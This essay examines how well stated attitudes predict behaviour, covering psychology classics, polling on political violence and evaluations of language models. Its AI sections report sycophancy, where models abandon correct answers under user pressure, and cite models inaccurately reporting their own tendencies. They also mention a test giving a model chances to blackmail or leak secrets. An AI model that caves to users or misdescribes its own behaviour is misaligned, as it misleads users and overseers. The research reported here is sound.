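# Stated Attitudes as Evidence of Behaviour in People and AI Models

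## Attitudes, dispositions and how a measure is validated

A stated attitude is the answer a person or an AI model gives when asked what they value, support or would do. Pollsters, psychologists and AI developers use these answers to predict behaviour, such as whether someone will vote or join a protest, or whether a chatbot will mislead its users. How well an answer supports the prediction depends on which attitude and which behaviour researchers measured, and how well they measured each.

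A language model can be wrong about how it would behave. In a small test reported in *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked Meta's Llama-3.3-70B how many times out of 100 it would change a correct exam answer if the user insisted that a different option was right. It answered 0 for every exam subject. When they staged the exchange with real questions, the model did abandon correct answers, more often in some subjects than in others. Researchers call this kind of yielding sycophancy.

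### From an attitude to an act

An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of a thing, a group or an action. For example, a tenant whose neighbours are planning a rent strike may think rent strikes are a fair tactic. She may also feel sympathy for the neighbours. Sympathy is a favourable feeling towards a cause or the people in it, and it does not commit her to approving any particular act. If she tells the organiser that she will withhold her November rent, she has stated an intention, which is a plan or readiness to perform one specific behaviour. Active support means helping or taking part in an action, or being ready to do so. A tenant who only approves of the strike or wishes the strikers well is not an active supporter.

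A tenant's behaviour is what she does with the rent in November. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under given conditions. For instance, she might pay whenever the landlord phones and withhold the rent whenever most of the neighbours on her staircase have withheld theirs. AI researchers often call a disposition a "propensity".

Each step along this line is an inference that can fail for its own reason. The tenant may tell an interviewer what she thinks he wants to hear, so even her attitude is uncertain. She may sympathise but form no intention to strike because she fears eviction. She may intend to strike and forget to cancel the standing order. Even if she withholds the rent once, she may not do so again with fewer neighbours beside her. The psychologist Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour treats intention as the last step before behaviour, and derives it from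 a person's attitude, what she thinks others expect, and how much control she believes she has. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) adapts this theory for language models. According to the compatibility principle, attitudes also predict behaviour best when the question and the act concern the same action, target, context and time.

For a language model, "attitude" and "intention" here describe the content of the text it produces. Using these words does not presuppose that the model feels or plans anything.

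Researchers still ask about attitudes mainly because asking takes much less work than observing behaviour. In one of Blandfort and Pawar's tests, a model plays an airline's customer service agent while a simulated customer presses for something the airline's rules forbid. They ran eight episodes per task, each of up to 40 steps, so measuring a single violation rate could take 320 steps. A question about the same situation takes one short prompt and a one-number reply.

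Some behaviour is also too rare to observe. In another of their tests, Claude Sonnet 5 had chances to blackmail, leak secrets or let someone die, and it took the harmful action in none of 480 runs. If those runs were independent draws from one rate, that result would still be compatible with a true rate of about 0.6%, or about 600 in every 100,000 runs. Other behaviour is too dangerous to stage, such as joining a riot, or lies in the future, such as voting in next year's election or buying an unreleased product.

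### Putting questions to a language model

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing. They then train it on examples and on people's ratings of replies, so that it follows instructions rather than just continuing the text.

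A prompt is the text a model receives. A developer can begin it with standing instructions, called the system prompt. A session is one conversation, and the model's input for each answer includes the conversation's earlier text. This matters when comparing what a model says with what it does, because its questionnaire answers are part of its input at the start of the test only if the questionnaire and the test share a session.

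The software draws tokens at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. A model's behaviour in a given situation is therefore a rate over repeated samples, and a single reply is a weak guide to it. Blandfort and Pawar asked their questions at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token, and sampled the behaviour repeatedly.

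An agent is a language model connected to tools and memory so that it can act over many steps, for example by changing a booking. Measuring behaviour requires deciding whether each reply or action counts as the behaviour in question. In the airline test, a log of the agent's commands is enough to decide this. For free-text replies, researchers commonly use an LLM judge, a language model that rates the outputs of other models, and any mistakes it makes carry over into the measurement. Blandfort and Pawar used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the judge, but gave Gemini's own replies to a different judge so that no model graded itself.

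### Reliability and validity

A self-report is what a person or model says about its own attitudes, traits or likely conduct. Researchers check it against observed behaviour, which is called the criterion. Both are measurements, and either can be poor.

Reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same result when repeated, on a scale from 0 to 1. One common way to estimate it is to split the repetitions into two halves and correlate them. Blandfort and Pawar found high reliabilities of 0.8 to 0.95 for the models' predictions. Yet the plain self-reports had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the models' behaviour across nine tests, so consistent answers can still be poor evidence of behaviour.

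Predictive validity, which is how well a measure forecasts the criterion, is missing in that case. Construct validity is whether a measure captures what it is said to measure, and it is as much a problem for behavioural tests as for questionnaires. The sycophancy test is an example. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which the challenge "Are you sure?" led chat models to drop a correct answer on 10 to 80% of items, depending on the model and the wording. It also points out that a model changes its answer only when the user's influence outweighs how firmly the model held it. Two models can therefore change their answers equally often even though one is easily swayed and the other was merely unsure.

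There is evidence that the distinction matters. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), eight current models with step-by-step reasoning switched off conceded on deep puzzles in 35.5% of conversations about items they could not solve and 3.5% of conversations about items they could. Conceding on a question one cannot answer is not clearly flattery. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that when a model lacks the space to finish its reasoning, caving in and correcting a real mistake behave like two outcomes of one tendency to change the answer, but with enough space they no longer do. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a finding that question format also affects results, with measured safety shifting by 5 to 20 percentage points between multiple-choice and open-ended phrasing.

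### Correlation and the limit set by noise

Researchers usually express predictive validity as a correlation, r. Write x for the stated figure in each case and y for the measured one, with x̄ and ȳ for their averages:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The numerator grows when cases with above-average statement scores also have above-average behaviour scores. The denominator scales the result to run from −1 to +1. A value of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no straight-line relation.

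Noise pulls r towards zero. Suppose each score is a true value plus a random error unrelated to anything else. Reliability is then the share of the score's variance that comes from the true values. Such errors do not, on average, change how the two scores vary together, but they do widen the spread of each score, and r divides by that spread. The result is a standard formula:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of measure × reliability of criterion)

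If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9 and a behavioural test has a reliability of 0.5, the square root of their product is √0.45, or about 0.67. The expected correlation between the two measures is then no more than about 0.67, even if stated and actual tendencies match perfectly. If the true correlation is 0.6, the expected measured correlation is about 0.4.

A measure can easily have a reliability as low as 0.5. Blandfort and Pawar measured sycophancy with 20 questions per exam subject. If a model gives way 30% of the time and all 20 questions count, chance alone gives the measured rate a standard error of about 10 percentage points. If the true rates also have a standard deviation of about 10 points across subjects, roughly half of the variance in the measured rates is noise. Using 80 questions per subject would raise the reliability to about 0.79 and the ceiling on r from 0.67 to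 about 0.84.

Blandfort and Pawar compute a similar ceiling for each model on each test. They use only the reliability of the behaviour, because they want to know how well a perfect, noise-free predictor could do, and they discard cases where that reliability is below 0.5. Without a ceiling, a low r could mean that the self-report is a poor predictor or that the test was too noisy for anything to predict its results. The formula assumes that the errors in the questionnaire and the test are independent. If the two share a session, something in the conversation may shift both results in the same direction and make the observed r too high.

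### Who, where and how often

Someone choosing between two chatbots wants to know which of them gives way more. A developer deciding where to add a warning needs to know in which subjects a particular model gives way. For a regulator with a maximum permitted rate, only the frequency will do. People often quote a single correlation as if it covered all of these. Some invented figures for how often two models drop a correct answer show why it cannot:

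| Exam subject | Model A, stated | Model A, measured | Model B, stated | Model B, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 5% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| History | 10% | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| Physics | 15% | 35% | 20% | 20% |

Within each model, the stated figures rank the subjects correctly, and r is 1. They are misleading for comparing the models, because B's are higher in every subject but A gives way twice as often. B's stated frequencies are exact, and A's are 20 points too low. The correlation within A doesn't reflect this error, because adding the same amount to every stated figure leaves r unchanged. An analyst who pooled all six pairs would get an r of −0.05 and might conclude that the statements were useless.

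For this reason, Blandfort and Pawar separately report r across situations within each model and the average gap between predicted and measured rates. Direct self-reports were on average 19 percentage points below the measured rates. Conversely, a forecast of 0% would exactly match the observed frequency in Claude Sonnet 5's 480 harmless runs, but r would be undefined because the behaviour never varied.

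Most surveys of people question each person once, so their correlations describe differences between people. Kocielnik and colleagues instead compute each correlation within one model, across about 54 combinations of temperature, seed, system prompt and questionnaire version, and present the results alongside figures from human studies. Even if the numbers are similar, they are evidence about different things, because the model correlations describe differences between settings of one model rather than between people.

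### Dispositions in a system that follows its prompt

A person's surroundings influence what she does, but a language model's output depends so heavily on its prompt that the phrase "its disposition" is ambiguous. Kocielnik and colleagues measured sycophancy in 11 models twice, once with a questionnaire earlier in the same session and once in a fresh session. The questionnaire answers were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.59 between the two arrangements, but the correlation for sycophantic behaviour was −0.02. In one model, Qwen 235B, the behavioural correlation was −0.96, so the settings that produced the most yielding in one arrangement produced the least in the other. This pattern is far too regular to be noise, and it shows that the presence of the questionnaire changed the behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that a model's dispositions depend on context and need not carry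 over to a new one.

On the modest reading, then, a disposition is a set of rates, one for each kind of situation. Combining them into one number makes the result depend on the mix of situations in the test. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) find this weakness in much current practice in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. In the puzzle results above, the rate was 35.5% on items beyond the models and 3.5% on the rest, so the same models would average 19.5% if half the items were beyond them and 6.7% if a tenth were.

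Romero-Alvarado and colleagues propose something more ambitious. They distinguish propensities, the systematic tendencies in a model's behaviour, from capabilities, and place each model at a point θ on a scale such as risk aversion. More capability never hurts, but a propensity can be too weak or too strong for a task. Offered $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500, a reckless model takes the long shot and an over-cautious one the $10, and both miss the option with the highest expected value. Each task therefore has a band of suitable values, from b₁ to b₂, and the probability of success is

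P = A × σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The first σ falls towards zero when θ is too low for the task, the second when it is too high. The number a sets how sharp the edges of the band are, and A scales the curve so that it reaches 1 in the middle. Given many tasks with known bands, the researchers choose the θ that makes the observed successes and failures most probable. They used prompts to shift models along the scale and were able to recover the shifts. They also found that a θ estimated on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on others. But since a prompt can change θ, an estimate describes a model only under a given prompt.

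The bands need validating too. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, extended the method to 28 propensities. One language model wrote the tasks, and another judged each task's band without seeing the intended one. On a seven-level scale, the two models chose the same band for 30.5% of tasks, and their bands were within one level of each other at both ends for 83.2%. Romero and colleagues say that this comparison checks the labels and does not yet measure the propensity of any AI system.

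A model may also have no internal representation of its disposition to draw on when it describes itself. Blandfort and Pawar interpret their results this way. They suggest that a model's reply to one prompt is represented in the computation that produces it, but that no single computation contains the rate at which the model behaves a certain way across many situations. That rate exists only in how the model would respond to each situation. If this is right, a model could have a stable disposition and still have no access to it when asked.

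## When people's attitudes predict their actions

Research on whether people do what they say goes back to the 1930s. In the best-known early study, the sociologist Richard LaPiere toured the United States with a young Chinese couple, at a time when anti-Chinese prejudice was common and US law still barred most Chinese immigration. They visited 251 hotels and restaurants, and only one refused to serve them. About six months later, LaPiere wrote to ask the same establishments whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 (92%) said no.

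These results, which LaPiere published in 1934, are weak evidence about the link between a person's attitude and that same person's conduct. The people who answered the letter may not have been the people who served the couple, an objection that Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, trace to a 1973 critique by Dillehay. The question was also about a whole "race", while the staff had met two neat, smiling guests travelling with a white American. Staff and policies could have changed in the six months between the visit and the letter, and 123 of the establishments never replied. LaPiere also wrote to places he had not visited and got similar answers, so the visits themselves probably did not provoke the refusals.

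A later study also does not show any one owner saying one thing and doing another, because it contacted different businesses by email and by telephone. In 2012 Howerton, Meltzer and Olson reported that bed and breakfasts declined or ignored emailed honeymoon requests more often when the sender was a man with a male partner. When the researchers telephoned a different sample, every bed and breakfast accepted the booking, whatever the caller's apparent sexual orientation. This suggests that refusing is easier by email than in conversation.

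LaPiere drew a narrower conclusion from his study than people usually do. According to *Attitudes versus actions* (Dockery and Bedeian, 1989), the discrepancy he found was between true attitudes, meaning tendencies to act in a certain way, and whatever an attitude questionnaire measures. He complained that social attitudes are seldom more than "a verbal response to a symbolic situation" (quoted in *Not all attitudes are created equal*, Sechrest, 2010). This complaint concerns construct validity and leaves open whether a better question would have predicted the behaviour.

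### Wicker's review

Researchers can avoid the main flaw in LaPiere's study by measuring the attitudes and behaviour of the same people. At first, they still found little connection between the two. Corey (1937) measured college students' attitudes to cheating, then gave them chances to cheat by letting them mark their own tests. The correlation between attitude and cheating was about 0.02.

By the late 1960s there were at least 45 studies of this general kind. The psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed the literature in 1969 and found that correlations between attitudes and behaviour were "rarely above .30, and often are near zero". A correlation of 0.30 is weak. If half of a group holds a favourable attitude and half of the group performs the act, it means that 65% of those with the favourable attitude act, compared with 35% of the others. Wicker doubted that people have stable attitudes that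 shape both their words and their actions.

Stated attitudes may predict behaviour poorly because people hide unpopular attitudes from researchers. If so, measures that are hard to fake should predict behaviour better. Researchers tried disguised questions and physical signs such as sweating and pupil size, but in the few studies that tested prediction, plain questions did better. Newer tests infer attitudes from reaction times. Ajzen and colleagues cite a 2013 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, in which these tests had average correlations with behaviour of only 0.15 for racial attitudes and 0.12 for intergroup attitudes. People do sometimes hide their attitudes, but measures designed to get around this have not predicted behaviour much better.

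### Matching the question to the act

Ajzen and the psychologist Martin Fishbein found a different fault in the early studies. Researchers had typically measured a broad attitude and then recorded a single act that was easy to observe. One study measured white participants' attitudes towards African Americans, then had them watch a Black or a white person sign or refuse to sign a petition for longer library hours, and recorded whether the participants signed it. Many things besides racial attitudes affect whether someone signs such a petition.

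Ajzen and Fishbein set out the compatibility principle, with its four elements of action, target, context and time, in a 1977 review. Suppose a pollster wants to know which tenants will join a march for a rent cap, and first asks, "Do you support tenants' rights?" This names only a broad target. The pollster can narrow the target to a rent cap in this city and specify the action as marching, since a supporter might prefer to vote or donate. The context is a march through the city centre with the tenants' union, and the time is this Saturday. The pollster can then have the tenant evaluate her own act, rather than just the cause, by asking, "How good or bad would it be for you to march for a rent cap with the tenants' union in the city centre this Saturday?"

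Narrow questions predict behaviour better only when the behaviour is also narrow. In one study, managers on an exercise programme said how much they intended to exercise over the next 12 months. Their answers correlated only 0.21 with how often they did the specific exercise they were prescribed, such as climbing stairs. A broad question needs a broad measure of behaviour, such as a count of many different acts. In Fishbein and Ajzen's 1974 study of 100 religious behaviours, general attitudes to religion mostly predicted single behaviours poorly, but they correlated between 0.61 and 0.71 with the total.

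Simple arithmetic explains why totals do so much better. Suppose every act has the same spread, correlates r with the attitude and correlates ρ with each of the other acts. The correlation between the attitude and the total of k acts is then

r(total) = r × √[k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)]

If an attitude has a correlation of r = 0.2 with each act, and the acts have a correlation of ρ = 0.1 with each other, the attitude's correlation with the total is 0.46 for 10 acts and 0.61 for 100. The correlation rises because each act also has its own causes, such as a free evening or an invitation from a friend, which partly cancel out in the total. Including a wide range of acts also improves construct validity, because no single act captures what people mean by being religious.

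The most direct evidence for the compatibility principle comes from a 1995 meta-analysis by Kraus, which included eight studies that varied only how well the question matched the act. Attitudes towards the act itself correlated 0.54 with behaviour, and general attitudes correlated 0.13. In the half-and-half group above, a correlation of 0.54 would mean that 77% of the favourable half and 23% of the other half act, while 0.13 would mean about 57% and 43%. Eight studies is a small number, but the design is strong because differences in topic or sample cannot explain the gap.

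Even a general attitude can predict a single act fairly well when the issue affects the person directly. Sivacek and Crano (1982) asked students about a proposed graduation exam, then recorded whether they signed a petition against it, whether they volunteered to help the campaign, and how many hours they pledged. Attitudes correlated with these separate acts at 0.24 to 0.42 among the third of students with the least at stake, and at 0.60 to 0.74 among the third with the most. Signing was an observed act, but the hours were only pledged.

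Attitudes also predict behaviour better when people form them through direct experience. In a 1977 experiment by Regan and Fazio, some participants tried several kinds of puzzle, while others only saw descriptions and examples that were already solved. All of them then rated their interest in the puzzles and had 15 minutes to play. The correlation between their ratings and the puzzles they chose was just over 0.5 for those who had tried the puzzles beforehand and about 0.2 for those who had not. Glasman and Albarracín found the same effect in a 2006 meta-analysis, and attributed it to attitudes formed through experience being less likely to change before the person acts.

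### The theory of planned behaviour

A tenant may think that marching is a good idea and still not go because her family would disapprove or because she has nobody to look after her children. Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour brings in these other reasons. It starts with her beliefs about the act's consequences. Each belief has a strength, meaning how likely she thinks the consequence is, and each consequence has a value to her. Her attitude towards the act is proportional to the sum of the products:

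attitude towards the act ∝ Σ (strength of belief × value of consequence)

Suppose she gives the march a 0.3 chance of helping to win a rent cap, which she values at +3. She is 0.9 sure of losing a day's pay, which she values at −2, and 0.8 sure of enjoying her neighbours' company, which she values at +1. The sum is 0.9 − 1.8 + 0.8 = −0.1. She strongly wants a rent cap, but her attitude towards marching for it is almost neutral.

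The theory then adds what she thinks other people expect of her, weighted by how much she wants to comply. This is the subjective norm. If her neighbours expect her to come and she cares what they think, it pushes her towards going. Next comes perceived behavioural control, her belief about how far she is able to take part, given her children, her working hours and her health. Together the three produce an intention:

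intention = w₁ × attitude + w₂ × subjective norm + w₃ × perceived control

Researchers estimate the weights from data, and the weights differ between behaviours and populations. Friends' opinions may matter most for one group, and practical obstacles for another.

Intention then leads to behaviour if the person has enough actual control. Someone who firmly intends to give blood cannot do so if the clinic finds her ineligible. Actual control is hard to measure, so researchers often use perceived control instead, which works only if people judge their situation accurately. The theory applies even when people's beliefs are false or their reasoning is careless. A tenant who wrongly believes that the police will arrest every marcher has an unfavourable attitude towards marching, and the theory predicts her behaviour from that belief.

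### How well intentions predict behaviour

Armitage and Conner (2001) found an average correlation of 0.47 between intention and behaviour across many kinds of behaviour. Other broad meta-analyses listed by Ajzen and colleagues found correlations between 0.45 and 0.62, and Sheeran's 2002 synthesis of such meta-analyses found 0.53. In a group where half the people intend to act and half do act, a correlation of 0.47 means that about 74% of those who intend to act do so, compared with 26% of those who do not. A survey with that accuracy is useful for predicting turnout at an event, but it will be wrong about roughly one person in four.

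Correlations also vary widely around the average. Intentions predict behaviour less well as time passes. In a reanalysis of studies of condom use, the correlation was 0.60 when researchers measured behaviour after a month and 0.12 when they waited a year. Stable intentions also predict behaviour better. Sheeran, Orbell and Trafimow (1999) asked students twice, five weeks apart, how much they intended to study over the winter vacation. Intention correlated 0.58 with the study days students later reported if their intentions had stayed fairly stable, and 0.08 if they had not. Researchers therefore need to ask twice to judge how far they can rely on a stated intention.

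A correlation does not show that intention causes behaviour. Someone who has exercised for years will probably intend to exercise and will probably do it, whether or not the intention has any effect. Webb and Sheeran (2006) addressed this by collecting 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions. They measured the changes as d, the difference between the treated and untreated groups' averages in standard deviations. Intentions changed by 0.66 and behaviour by 0.36. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the untreated group and a higher behaviour score than about 64%.

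The drop from 0.66 to 0.36 is about as large as the correlations imply, so it need not mean that people failed to follow through. If the whole correlation of 0.47 were due to intention causing behaviour, raising intention by 0.66 standard deviations would raise behaviour by 0.47 × 0.66, or about 0.31, slightly less than the observed 0.36. This supports the view that intentions influence behaviour, though an intervention can also work in other ways, such as by teaching a skill.

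Some people fail to act because they forget. Asking them to decide when, where and how they will do something makes them more likely to do it. Across 94 samples, such plans improved people's success at reaching their goals by 0.65 standard deviations.

### The Campbell paradigm

The theory of planned behaviour treats a statement and an act as separate events with a chain of causes between them. In 1963 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that both express one underlying disposition, and that one of them is usually harder to do. He used LaPiere's study as his example. Refusing Chinese guests in a letter is easier than turning two away at the front desk. A strongly prejudiced innkeeper would do both, and an unprejudiced one would do neither. A moderately prejudiced innkeeper would refuse them by letter but accept them in person, which Campbell called a pseudo-inconsistency.

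Florian Kaiser and colleagues revived the idea in 2010 as the Campbell paradigm. Kaiser and Wilson (2019), in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, describe how it measures attitudes. Every act has a cost, which includes effort, time, money and the risk of disapproval. The costs put the acts in an order, and a person's attitude shows in how far up that order she is willing to go. Campbell had used a strict version in which anyone who does a costly act also does every cheaper one. Kaiser and colleagues replaced it with the Rasch model, which allows exceptions by predicting only a probability:

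P(act) = σ(attitude − cost), where σ is the same function as in the propensity formula

A person whose attitude equals an action's difficulty has a 50% probability of doing it. In the invented example below, three tenants have attitudes of −1, 1 and 3. Agreeing in a survey that the city needs a rent cap has a difficulty of −2, signing a petition 0, and joining the march 3.

| Tenant | Agrees in the survey | Signs the petition | Joins the march |
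|---|---|---|---|
| Lukewarm (−1) | 73% | 27% | 2% |
| Moderate (1) | 95% | 73% | 12% |
| Committed (3) | 99% | 95% | 50% |

If chance affects each act separately, the moderate tenant has a 61% probability of agreeing, signing the petition and staying home from the march. Her attitude is strong enough for the two easier acts but too weak for the third, so she has not lied or changed her mind. A tenant who marched but refused to sign would be harder to explain. The moderate tenant has about a 3% probability of doing that.

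The table also shows why agreement in a survey is weak evidence of active support. Nearly three-quarters of lukewarm tenants agree, but almost none march. Signing the petition distinguishes lukewarm tenants from moderate ones much better than agreement does, and only marching distinguishes moderate tenants from committed ones.

How hard an act is can also help a researcher judge which answers to trust. In the health studies that Sheeran reviewed in 2002, people who did not intend to use condoms, attend a cancer screening or exercise rarely did so, but between 26% and 57% of those who did intend to did not. Linn (1965) found something similar with observed behaviour, after asking white female students whether they would release photographs of themselves with a Black man for use in improving race relations. Those who said no went on to sign very few releases, and only about half of the most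 willing did what they had said. People who said no in these studies usually acted accordingly, whereas those who said no in LaPiere's study did not. On Campbell's account the two results are consistent, because in each case the people who didn't act as they had said were those who had committed themselves to the harder act.

Critics, and at first Campbell himself, worried that the reasoning was circular. If a researcher infers a tenant's attitude from her marching, the attitude cannot then explain why she marched. Kaiser and Wilson answer that researchers must measure the attitude with one set of responses and use it to predict different ones. For example, a researcher could estimate the tenant's attitude from her survey answers and whether she signed the petition, and then predict whether she will march.

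### Where the two accounts disagree

Both accounts can explain why the tenant stays at home. The theory of planned behaviour attributes it to her neutral attitude towards marching, and the Campbell paradigm to her moderate attitude towards the cause. They differ about people who say they will act and then do not. If the Campbell paradigm is right, these people should have weaker attitudes than those who follow through. Ajzen, Brown and Carvajal (2004) tested this by asking participants to contribute to a scholarship fund, both hypothetically and with real money. Participants who agreed only when the money was hypothetical had attitudes towards contributing that were no less favourable than those of participants who agreed both times. Sheeran found a similar pattern in data on exercise.

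These results count against Campbell's explanation as a general one, though Ajzen was testing a rival to his own theory, and a rough attitude scale can miss a real difference between two groups. Kaiser and colleagues found evidence for Campbell's explanation. They ordered 50 environmental behaviours by difficulty and could predict how likely a person was to perform each one from that person's overall attitude and the behaviour's difficulty.

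The accounts also differ on what happens when someone tries to change behaviour. In the Campbell paradigm, suppose the union makes the march easier and its cost in the table falls from 3 to 2. The probability of marching rises from 2% to 5% for the lukewarm tenant, from 12% to 27% for the moderate one and from 50% to 73% for the committed one. The odds of marching rise by the same factor, about 2.7, whatever the tenant's attitude. In the theory of planned behaviour, the effect depends on what each person believes. Free childcare would help a tenant who had stayed away because of her children but make little difference to one who feared arrest. Supporters of the Campbell paradigm say that it fits most people, and *Attitudes and Defaults Save Lives and Protect the Environment Jointly and Compensatorily* reports that, in research on environmental attitudes, it has held for about 95% of people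 in a given society.

A third disagreement is about what to ask. Under the compatibility principle, researchers should ask about the specific act, while under the Campbell paradigm they should measure the general attitude well and estimate how difficult the act is. Kaiser and Wilson tested the Campbell paradigm on data from the 1984 US presidential election, using 44 statements and feelings about Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale from 2,257 respondents. With one overall attitude score, they could tell Reagan voters from Mondale voters 87% of the time, compared with 58% without it.

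That is an accurate prediction of a single act from a general attitude, but it does little to decide between the accounts. Preferring one candidate to the other is very close to choosing between them on a ballot, so the compatibility principle would also predict a strong link. Voting for Reagan also took the same trip to the polling station as voting for Mondale, so the test gave little evidence about the role of difficulty. Kaiser and Wilson acknowledge that the 44 items lacked the theoretically grounded order of difficulty that their method normally requires. For single acts in general, Kraus's figures of 0.54 and 0.13 are better evidence, and they favour asking about the act.

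### Limits of the evidence

Much of this research compares one self-report with another. The students reported their own study days, and the 1984 respondents reported their own votes. Someone who exaggerates how much she intends to exercise may also exaggerate how much she exercised, and this shared error would inflate the correlation. Self-reports may also obscure how quickly intentions become less predictive. In a 1994 meta-analysis by Randall and Wolff, correlations between intentions and behaviour fell from 0.65 for intervals of less than a day to 0.40 for a year or more, but the decline was statistically significant only in studies with objective measures of behaviour. The Campbell paradigm has the same problem. Its measures of environmental attitudes typically consist of people's reports of their own past behaviour, according to *Environmental Attitudes in 28 European Countries Derived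 From Atheoretically Compiled Opinions*.

The behaviours are also mostly ordinary. Ajzen and colleagues' examples for intentions come largely from health and everyday life, such as exercise, diet, condom use and studying, which are legal and which many people do often. An average of 0.47 for such behaviour is little evidence about acts that are rare, illegal or dangerous, which is a problem for polls on political violence. When hardly anyone intends to do something, intentions cannot show who will do it. For example, very few young children intend to use illegal drugs, so asking them does not help to predict which of them will use drugs later.

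People also answer questionnaires in calm conditions but may have to act in very different ones. New army recruits may sincerely expect to be brave under fire without knowing how frightened they will be. Armies therefore train with live ammunition, and Ajzen and colleagues suggest that such realistic exercises also give recruits a more accurate idea of how they will behave.

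## What a single question about support leaves mixed together

Pollsters who study political violence can seldom observe what their respondents do later, so they estimate support for an action from answers alone. They weight the answers so that the sample matches the population in age, sex and region, then multiply the share of yeses by the size of the population. *Measuring Political Mobilization* (Moskalenko and McCauley, 2009) gives an example of how far this estimate can be from the number of people who act. After the suicide bombings in London in July 2005, pollsters asked British Muslims whether further attacks of that kind would be justified. Five per cent said yes, which projects to about 50,000 of roughly a million adults. When Moskalenko and McCauley wrote, police had arrested only a few hundred British Muslims on suspicion of terrorism.

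Respondents who gave the same answer for different reasons remain mixed together even after weighting makes up for a shortage of young people in the sample.

### What a yes can mean

Suppose a pollster asks a city's tenants, "Do you support the rent strike?" A tenant who says yes could mean any of these things:

| Level | What she means | A question about that level alone |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding a grievance | She can see why the strikers are angry | "Do the strikers have a real complaint?" |
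| Sympathy with people | She feels for the strikers | "How do you feel about the strikers?" |
| Thinking the act justified | They have a right to withhold rent, wise or not | "Is it acceptable for them to withhold rent?" |
| Approval | She is glad that they are doing it | "Is it a good thing that they are withholding rent?" |
| Readiness to help | She would give money to the strike fund | "Would you give £20 to the strike fund?" |
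| Readiness to act | She would withhold her own rent | "Will you withhold your rent in November?" |

Only the last two levels are active support. People do not have to pass through the levels in order. A tenant might lend her striking brother money even though she thinks the strike is a mistake, and another tenant might defend the strikers' rights without liking them. A yes does not show which of these a respondent has in mind, and the same is true when a language model has to choose between fixed answers.

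### Two populations with the same result

Suppose a pollster asks two populations the same question about support, and each population has four groups. Would-be actors are ready to take part in some action. Approvers think the action is good but would not take part, and sympathisers feel for the people involved without approving of what they do. The rest have no favourable view of any kind. The figures below are invented.

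| Group | Chance of a yes | Share of A | Yeses in A | Share of B | Yeses in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would-be actors | 0.9 | 2% | 1.8% | 10% | 9.0% |
| Approvers | 0.8 | 8% | 6.4% | 8% | 6.4% |
| Sympathisers | 0.4 | 30% | 12.0% | 12% | 4.8% |
| The rest | 0 | 60% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Total | | 100% | 20.2% | 100% | 20.2% |

In both polls, 20.2% of people say yes, but B has five times as many people who would act. They make up about 9% of those who say yes in A and about 45% in B.

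The pollster cannot work back from the total to the groups, because she has only one equation:

share of yeses = Σ (share of each group × its chance of a yes)

Even if she knew each group's chance of a yes, she would still have three unknown shares, since the fourth follows from the other three. A result of 20.2% fits a population in which nobody is ready to act and just over half sympathise, but it also fits one in which 22.4% are ready to act and nobody else has any sympathy. Increasing the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 people would cut the margin of error on the 20.2% from about 2.5 percentage points to about 0.25, but the share ready to act could still be anything from 0 to 22.4%.

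A second question helps if the groups answer it differently. Suppose that 80% of would-be actors and 10% of approvers say yes to "Would you take part yourself?", and nobody else does. Then 2.4% of respondents say yes in A and 8.8% in B. To recover all four shares, the pollster would need three such questions and good estimates of how each group answers them. In practice, some people in the other groups would also say yes because they didn't read the question properly.

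### The Sun's poll of British Muslims

In November 2015, shortly after the terrorist attacks in Paris, the British newspaper the Sun commissioned a telephone poll of 1,003 British Muslims. Respondents chose which of several statements was closest to their view. The options included having "a lot of sympathy", "some sympathy" or "no sympathy" with "young Muslims who leave the UK to join fighters in Syria" (the media law blog Inforrm, 2015; Prospect's *What does the Sun's poll say about Muslims*). Five per cent chose "a lot" and 14% chose "some", according to a Times clarification quoted in iMediaEthics' *1 in 5 British Muslims Sympathize with ISIS stories were 'Misleading'*.

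On 23 November the Sun's front page carried the headline "1 in 5 Brit Muslims' sympathy for jihadis". A photograph of Mohammed Emwazi, the Islamic State (IS) militant known as Jihadi John, appeared beside it with a caption that began "Support".

The question had not mentioned IS, and several groups were fighting in Syria, some of them against IS. People could also join fighters without fighting themselves. Full Fact's *Do one in five UK Muslims sympathise with Britons fighting for IS?* (2015) points out that some women had gone to Syria and married fighters. Most people also use the word "sympathy" for an emotion rather than a political position, as the polling analyst Matt Singh observed in LSE's *The Sun and the 1 in 5*. A father who pitied a neighbour's misguided son could truthfully have said he had a lot of sympathy. The choice between "some" and "a lot" records how strong the feeling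 is but not what kind it is.

The Sun defended its story in an editorial, quoted by Channel 4, which insisted that nobody who agreed with the statement "was in any doubt which fighters we meant". It also told the press regulator, as Press Gazette reports, that earlier questions in the interview had mentioned IS, that most people who left to join fighters in Syria were joining IS, and that sympathy in the sense of sorrow was still sympathy. The point about earlier questions has some force, because people do interpret a vague question in the light of the ones before it. But even if every respondent was thinking of IS, their answers were about the young people who left. And if sympathy can mean sorrow, it is poor evidence for a caption about support.

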